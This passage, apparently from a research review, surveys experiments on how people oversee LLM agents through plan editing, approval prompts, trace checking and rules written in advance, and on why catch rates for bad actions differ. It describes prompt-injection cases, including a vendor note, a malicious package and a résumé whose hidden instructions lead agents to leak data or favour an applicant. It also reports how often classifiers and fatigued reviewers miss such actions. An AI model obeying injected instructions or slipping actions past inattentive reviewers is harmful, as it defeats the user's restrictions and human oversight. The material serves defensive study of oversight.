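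Users who edited the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who controlled execution could correct or replace each action before it ran, and have the agent repeat a step if they didn't like the result. Of the 121 users who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Of the 124 who controlled execution, 114 stepped in at least once. In total, users specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times.

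All this involvement made little difference on average. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in the right result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Agent alone | User controls execution | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
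| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, but editing the plan clearly helped in the currency task and clearly did harm in the alarm task. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could run only one action per step, so it always missed the second. Users could fix this by splitting the step. Editing raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but about nine in ten attempts still failed. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and some users introduced errors. When the agent then carried out the edited plan by itself, its success rate was 20 points lower than without editing. Flawed plans like the first would therefore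 have to be more than twice as common as correct plans like the second for editing to raise the overall success rate.

On a five-point scale of plan quality, editing the plan lowered the average score in all three tasks where the plan started out correct, from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It also lowered the score for the TV repair, whose plan was already flawed. Controlling execution was less risky. It helped significantly with the trip to Japan and did no significant harm to the final result in any task.

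Letting people edit plans or control execution did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to the right outcome, and in every group their answers matched the plan's quality about half of the time. Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit plans trusted each of the three flawed ones, and the groups that could edit were hardly more critical. People who could edit felt less confident about the plans, and those who controlled execution felt less confident about that stage, but this general doubt didn't help them tell good work from bad. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and controlling execution took more effort.

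A list of options would need to show more than function names to prevent most of the agent's errors. Of the 717 attempts in which the agent's plan had the top quality score, 235 ended in the wrong result. The agent picked the wrong function in only 2.6% of these failures, filled in the wrong details in 48.9%, and failed to produce a valid action in the rest.

None of the experiments described here compares selection with per-action approval for an LLM agent. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, users who controlled execution could approve, criticize or replace an action on the same screen, so the results can't show which of these powers mattered. Straitouri and colleagues compared people choosing from narrowed lists with unaided people and with the AI alone, but not with people who accepted or rejected the AI's single best move. A direct test would give two groups the same agent and tasks, show one group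 several complete actions and the other only the top one, and count the wrong actions each group let through.

### How recommendations and defaults steer people

A marked recommendation can lead people away from the right action even when that action is on the list. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. To cut the carbohydrates in each meal, participants chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the experimenters had it misidentify the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

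Without the AI, people picked the right ingredient to replace 42% of the time. This rose to 56% when they saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. But on the meals that the AI got wrong, they picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same meals without help, even though the right answer was on the list in both cases.

The Japan trip task in *Plan-Then-Execute* had a similar result. The agent drew up several itineraries and preselected the first, which didn't match the user's request. Users who controlled execution could switch to another, but more than three quarters of their attempts still ended in the wrong result. The preselection may have influenced them, or they may not have wanted to check each itinerary against the request's 11 details. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every user saw the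 same preselection.

The two explanations would call for different remedies. If the preselection is the problem, the designer can show the itineraries with none selected. If checking is too much work, pointing out which requested sights and dates each itinerary leaves out would help more. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

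The order of the options may also matter, but none of these experiments varied it. The wildfire game showed the options on a map, so they had no order. In the trip to Japan, the wrong itinerary was both listed first and preselected. To separate the effect of order from that of preselection, a designer could shuffle the options for each user and check whether people choose an option more often when it is listed first.

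### Making a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion

If a suggestion steers people, one possible remedy is to have them decide before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others meant to make people think. In the first, participants chose their ingredients, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice. In the second, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, and in the third, it appeared only if they clicked a button.

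Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, 48% of people's answers followed it, compared with 64% among people who saw the suggestion immediately. The share of right answers on these meals rose from 8% to 27%, well below the 49% for people without AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

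Overall, people chose the right ingredient about as often with the three designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, falling from about 72% to 67%. As with approval, accepting that drop is worthwhile only when following a wrong suggestion does more damage than rejecting a right one, which was not the case for these meals.

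Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a short delay. Participants found all three more complex than immediate suggestions. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. On meals where the AI was wrong, their rate of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while other participants showed no clear improvement.

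*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from having clinicians give their own analysis before seeing an LLM's. In the trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave their own first. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses and commented on the disagreements. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The score was 75% with ordinary reference materials and 87% for the AI alone.

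Clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine percentage points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. This part of the test is the closest to choosing an agent's next action. But the AI was already better than the clinicians, so being steered by it usually helped. The trial would have been a harder test of over-reliance if it had included many cases that the AI got wrong, as the meal experiment did.

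The trial also shows how a commit-first design can fail for a technical reason. Clinicians in that group pasted their own answers into the chat before the AI gave its analysis, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. This suggests that the AI was repeating some of the clinicians' own opinions. The software can avoid this by having the model produce its answer before it receives the person's.

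Asking people to question a plan may work when asking for their own solution isn't practical. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to name an assumption behind one of the steps, and a second had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

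The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions brought no further benefit. Participants thought the question about what would happen if a step changed was more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective version. A question about assumptions suits the kettle case because the assistant's plan assumes that the later order is the duplicate, and a customer who has to name that assumption may well remember the open box.

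Such measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three ways of making participants think failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among those who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

Asking users to commit to an answer before they see the LLM agent's answer makes most sense when they already know something relevant. The refund assistant could ask the customer which kettle to return before it names an order, but asking the customer to predict its next search would only slow them down. In a run with dozens of actions, a designer would have to save the question for the few decisions where the user's answer could change the result.

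### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

A person overseeing an agent can get better results than the person would alone, but worse results than the agent would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, all of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

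On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The outcome depended heavily on who was stronger:

- When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with g = 0.46.
- When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI, with g = −0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When it was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made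 the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The type of task mattered too. The human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Few experiments covered creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance. Selecting an agent's next action from a list is a choice among fixed options, even when the agent's overall task is creative. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

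These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

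Results were better when people and AI divided the work. The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments in which the designers assigned each side's part in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between experiments don't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. But the idea fits the kettle case, where the agent is better at finding the orders and only the customer can see which box is open.

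Both meta-analyses measure performance on a task with a known standard, so they can't show whether people valued making the choice themselves. They also cover few situations like a long agent run, where one choice affects what the person can choose next.

The wildfire game is an exception to the pattern. Its players chose among fixed options and were much worse than the AI, and human-AI combinations usually lose the most under those conditions. The likely reason for the exception is that most systems let people overrule the AI completely, while the ε rule let them overrule it only in favor of an action it scored almost as highly. Limiting people's authority may therefore have made their remaining choices useful. For tasks where people are better than the AI, the 2024 meta-analysis suggests offering a longer list and letting users type in their own action.

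## Experiments in which people approve or check what the agent proposes

Other experiments have measured how often people reject an agent's bad proposals. The rates range from under 10% to about 75%, depending on how common the bad proposals were, what the screen showed and what else people had to do.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Claude Code repeatedly asked them for permission to run commands as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

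The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier that Claude Code uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only the tester or only the classifier caught, and the other figures follow:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
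| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People added little to the classifier because they rarely caught the commands it missed. They caught 6 of its 116 misses, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Rejecting every command that either the tester or the classifier objected to would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to only 89.6%. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognize too.

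Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but perhaps not all of it. Testers who click through prompts without reading them may also complete more prompts, so careless testers could make up a larger share of those who reached 50.

A catch rate of 13.6% is less than half the break-even rate in the refund example, although asking even a poor reviewer is worthwhile when a command can wipe a database. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers with a real project at stake might read more closely, though there are signs that many don't. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in daily work, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 61% of developers who carefully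 review most of an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without a close look.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain a change in its default settings. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%. Nobody in the experiment chose from a list of actions, so it can't show whether that would have worked better.

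Willison (2026), a software blogger, discusses the results in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. One worry is a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before it runs the tests. The command to fetch them looks routine but runs a program that steals data. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

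Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Reviewing well is easier when reviews are rare and the reviewer has time for each one. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough.

### When a harmless-looking step completes a forbidden task

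Hossain and colleagues built their experiment around requests like the invoice one mentioned earlier, which look harmless on their own. In full, that example runs as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions.
3. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
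4. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file at step 3, but an ordinary approval prompt shows only step 4. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request.

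The approval screen begins with the user's original restriction, word for word. Below it are the exact action that will run and a sentence about its combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The information comes from software that records each tool call and which files the agent made from which others, not from the agent's own account.

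Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the screen, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
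| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to their consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Showing them the log with the user's restriction cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description. Linking the same facts to their consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so linking the facts may have helped a lot or not at all.

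The linked screen also takes more effort. Someone who answered 50 requests at the median speed would need about 28 minutes with the linked screen and 14 with the plain prompt. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43. The extra effort may be acceptable for a few messages that leave the company, but probably not for every file the agent opens.

The linked screen was no better than the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files. The experiment showed participants only correct statements, so it didn't test whether they would notice a confident but wrong one, which could itself cause over-reliance.

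In a separate test without people, the recording software flagged 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues then had the software block every action it flagged or couldn't judge. With one agent, unsafe actions went through in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and with another in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks.

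This test used a complete record of what the agent had done. When part of the record was missing, the software detected 64% of cumulative violations instead of 86%, and blocking all the uncertain cases reduced completion of harmless tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest that software settle the clear cases and people review the uncertain ones, with a note of what is missing from the record, which would give reviewers fewer but harder requests.

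### Checking an answer from the agent's trace

Agents that research a question usually show a trace so that the user can check how they reached the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system described earlier, and the first appears to draw on the same sessions as that system's user study.

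In the first study, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished runs. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a text that cited its evidence, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used for different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the gap.

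When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without revealing an error inside one of them. The kettle assistant's trace would also look reasonable, but a list of its assumptions could expose the mistake.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace. The reported averages imply the counts in the first two rows below.

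| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new display. They took about 40 seconds less to catch each one, although with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident when they missed an error, which could matter because a reviewer who has doubts may look again or ask a colleague.

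Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The display marked a requirement as met if it was met according to the agent's trace, even when the trace was wrong. They also note that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Someone checking an unimportant answer at work is unlikely to redo the task.

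### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Websites sometimes use *dark patterns*, designs that push visitors into choices against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether people who oversee an agent can protect it from dark patterns. They built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks by themselves and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, in eight more.

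Participants oversaw Operator by watching a recording of it at work, which they could pause. Skipping ahead counted as an objection, and letting the recording play counted as approval, as in designs where the user watches and can interrupt.

People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator, averaged over the 16 patterns. Tang and colleagues describe oversight as an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that the avoidance rate was higher with oversight in 10, the same in four and lower in two.

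Much of this result was due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. People overseeing it avoided those 11 patterns 98% of the time on average. On the other five, where the agent had left the decision to a person, they avoided the patterns only 54% of the time, though this was better than the 33% they managed without the agent.

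Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when overseeing the agent than when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

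Approval and interruption both make this narrowing of attention likely, because they show the user only one course of action. Several participants wanted something closer to selection. They were happy to let the agent fill in forms and find settings, but wanted it to ask when there were several reasonable options. One suggested that it list the top three choices and let the user decide. The experiment didn't test that design.

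### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with approving each action and with automatic review by a model. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

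One group approved or rejected every action, and for another group a model reviewed them. The third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than per-action approval did, and 14.5 points fewer than the model, although people could set the rules calmly in advance instead of facing 18 prompts in a row. Yan's figures imply that the rules caught about 40% of the excessive actions, per-action approval about 60% and the model about 54%.

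The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them when the action came up. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but seeing fewer didn't make them stricter. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel already protected, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

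Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as excessive, even one the participant welcomed. Still, people who approved each action in Yan's study did about as well as the model, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than its classifier. One difference is that Yan's participants knew the task and could compare each action with it.

### Why catch rates differ so much

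Another experiment helps to separate the possible causes because it changed the warning but kept the tasks the same. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each to complete with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate. The experimenters had compromised the agent in every task. In the hiring task, they hid instructions in a résumé for the agent to favor one applicant.

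Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. Among people who saw a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes inconsistently. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, which is a looser standard than rejecting a bad action.

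| Experiment | Share of bad cases | Cases per person | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, warning at the start | All | 3 tasks | 9% (noticed) |
| Anthropic | One per session | More than 50 prompts in long sessions | 14% |
| Li and colleagues, interrupting alert | All | 3 tasks | 25% (noticed) |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 12 requests | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Half | 8 answers | 54% |
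| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | 18 actions | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | Half | 12 requests | 76% |

The share of bad cases can't explain this order by itself. The share does fit the contrast between Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and the volunteers who saw an unsafe request every other time. But Li and colleagues made every case bad, and their participants noticed the least. They had no reason to think the agents were compromised, so the share people expect may matter more than the actual share.

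Warnings help, especially when they interrupt people. Only 24% of the people who got the warning at the start noticed it. But three quarters of those who saw the interrupting alert still reported nothing unusual, so a warning alone doesn't bring people up to the rates in the lower half of the table.

Session length explains only part of Anthropic's low figure. Its testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, still far below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues measured with their plainest prompt. Anthropic's commands were also no harder to spot, since they were clearly dangerous as written, while two thirds of the unsafe requests in the Hossain experiment looked harmless without their history.

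Of the differences between these experiments, whether people had other work to do best matches the order of the table. In the experiments with higher catch rates, judging the agent's proposals or answers was the whole task. Anthropic's testers were trying to get through a coding session, and Li and colleagues' participants were trying to choose a candidate or answer their mail. One of them explained that they had been concentrating on solving the problems. Most people who use an agent at work also have other work to do, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to ordinary approval. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them varied this factor by itself.

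### Rare errors and attention

None of these experiments varied the share of bad proposals either. Psychologists have for many years varied how often targets appear in visual search, the kind of task that airport baggage screeners and radiologists perform. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in a simulated screening task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

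People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognizing them, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. Suppose a reviewer rates how suspicious each of an agent's requests seems. Harmless requests average 0 and bad ones 1.5, and the ratings for each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who rejects everything above 0.75 catches 77% of the bad requests and refuses 23% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold to 2, they catch only 31% and refuse 2%, although they are just as good at telling bad requests from harmless ones.

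*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change (g = 0.13). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. Professionals did not differ reliably from beginners.

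Raising the threshold makes sense if the only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible. If one request in 100 is bad, the best threshold in the example is about 3.8, which catches just 1% of the bad requests. But counting every mistake equally means treating the refusal of a harmless command and the approval of one that deletes a database as equally bad. If wrongly approving a command does 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the best threshold returns to 0.75. Reviewers therefore need to know how much damage a wrongly approved command would do, as well as what a dangerous command looks like.

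Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Someone who approves an agent's commands gets similar but rougher feedback, since each command that runs without trouble suggests that approving it was right. But if a command leaks data, the user may see no sign of it.

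People's minds also wander more when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four screens, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in miss rates between the groups. If the same is true of approval prompts, shorter review sessions should help. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment could come from mind wandering, a rising threshold or both.

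*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, while a screening image stays until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays, so it resembles screening in this respect. But understanding what a command will do is quite different from finding a shape, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts in which targets were common and they received feedback, but this also led to more false alarms.

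An agent's harness could copy this remedy by occasionally showing the reviewer a fake bad request that can't run, then telling them whether they caught it. This would also measure their catch rate. Alternatively, the harness could raise the share of bad requests by having software clear the obviously harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are bad and the software clears 950, including one of the bad ones. The reviewer then sees 50 requests, nine of them bad, so the share of bad requests rises from 1% to 18%. The bad action that the software cleared runs without review.

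## Usage records from deployed agents

Usage records cover ordinary work over many months and show which decisions people keep when they are free to hand them over to an agent. But companies that run agents rarely know which proposals in their users' sessions were bad, so they can't use approval and interruption rates to work out what share of bad proposals users catch. Experimenters can measure that share because they plant the bad proposals themselves. Most of the published usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studies.

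### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents, which the company could analyze only individually. Claude classified the records. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them, so they could check Claude's labels only against internal data.

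Among Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic hadn't yet released its classifier, so neither a person nor a second model approved individual actions in these sessions.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

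Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. Interruptions nearly doubled, so inattention alone probably doesn't explain why these users stopped approving every step, though it may contribute.

But interruptions could rise without users paying closer attention. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad action, which they could otherwise do by rejecting the prompt. Longer turns also leave more time for something to go wrong. For example, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns, with 5 actions per turn, would interrupt once per 100 actions. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns, with 20 actions per turn, would interrupt less than once per 200 actions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

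The averages may also combine users who behave differently. Those who turn approvals off may not be the ones who interrupt more, and people who found the agent hard to control may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Users did not always interrupt because the agent had made a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. Other users interrupted because they found the agent slow or already had what they needed. If the one-third share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

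Better evidence suggests that some people delegate a lot because they know what they are doing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. Each prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success supported by evidence such as passing tests 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 15% for experts and 4% for novices. These success rates compare sessions of similar kind and value.

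The measures overlap, however. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent, and the success rating could be based on the user saying that the work was done. Knowing the task well is also different from having used Claude Code 750 times. So the records are evidence against the idea that experienced users ignore the agent, but they don't show that these users catch more of its mistakes. To show that, Anthropic would need to report the share of harmful actions that users at each level of experience stopped in time.

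### When the agent stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. From samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic lists the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
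| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Selection is already common in one deployed agent, Claude Code, which stopped to offer users a choice about three times as often as it stopped to get approval, not counting the permission prompts that the harness imposes. But the choices were between approaches, which may each take many actions, and the model decided when to offer them. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and doesn't report how often users took the first option or wanted one that wasn't offered.

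In customers' own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. They also count any involvement, so they don't show how often a person decided on the action.

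Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its records show experienced users moving away from such approval, but they include no comparison of the harm done with and without it. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding the requirement.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

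In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate for permission prompts as 93%. Neither post explains how the company measured this rate, so the difference may not be a trend.

One explanation for the gap is that people use their judgment on plans but click through the prompts. Users can judge a plan because they know what they want done, but a prompt may show a shell command they can't easily read. Prompts may also come up dozens of times in a task, while a plan comes up once. This explanation fits the results of Anthropic's study of expertise, in which a model read session transcripts and judged that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

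But people could reject far more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. A perfect reviewer would reject 2% of commands and 40% of plans if those were the shares that deserved rejection. Most commands an agent runs are routine, while a first plan for an ambiguous request often needs changes. Some rejections may mean only that the user wanted to add a step. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to review the agent's work. Once a user has agreed to a plan, most of the commands that carry it out will be what they expect.

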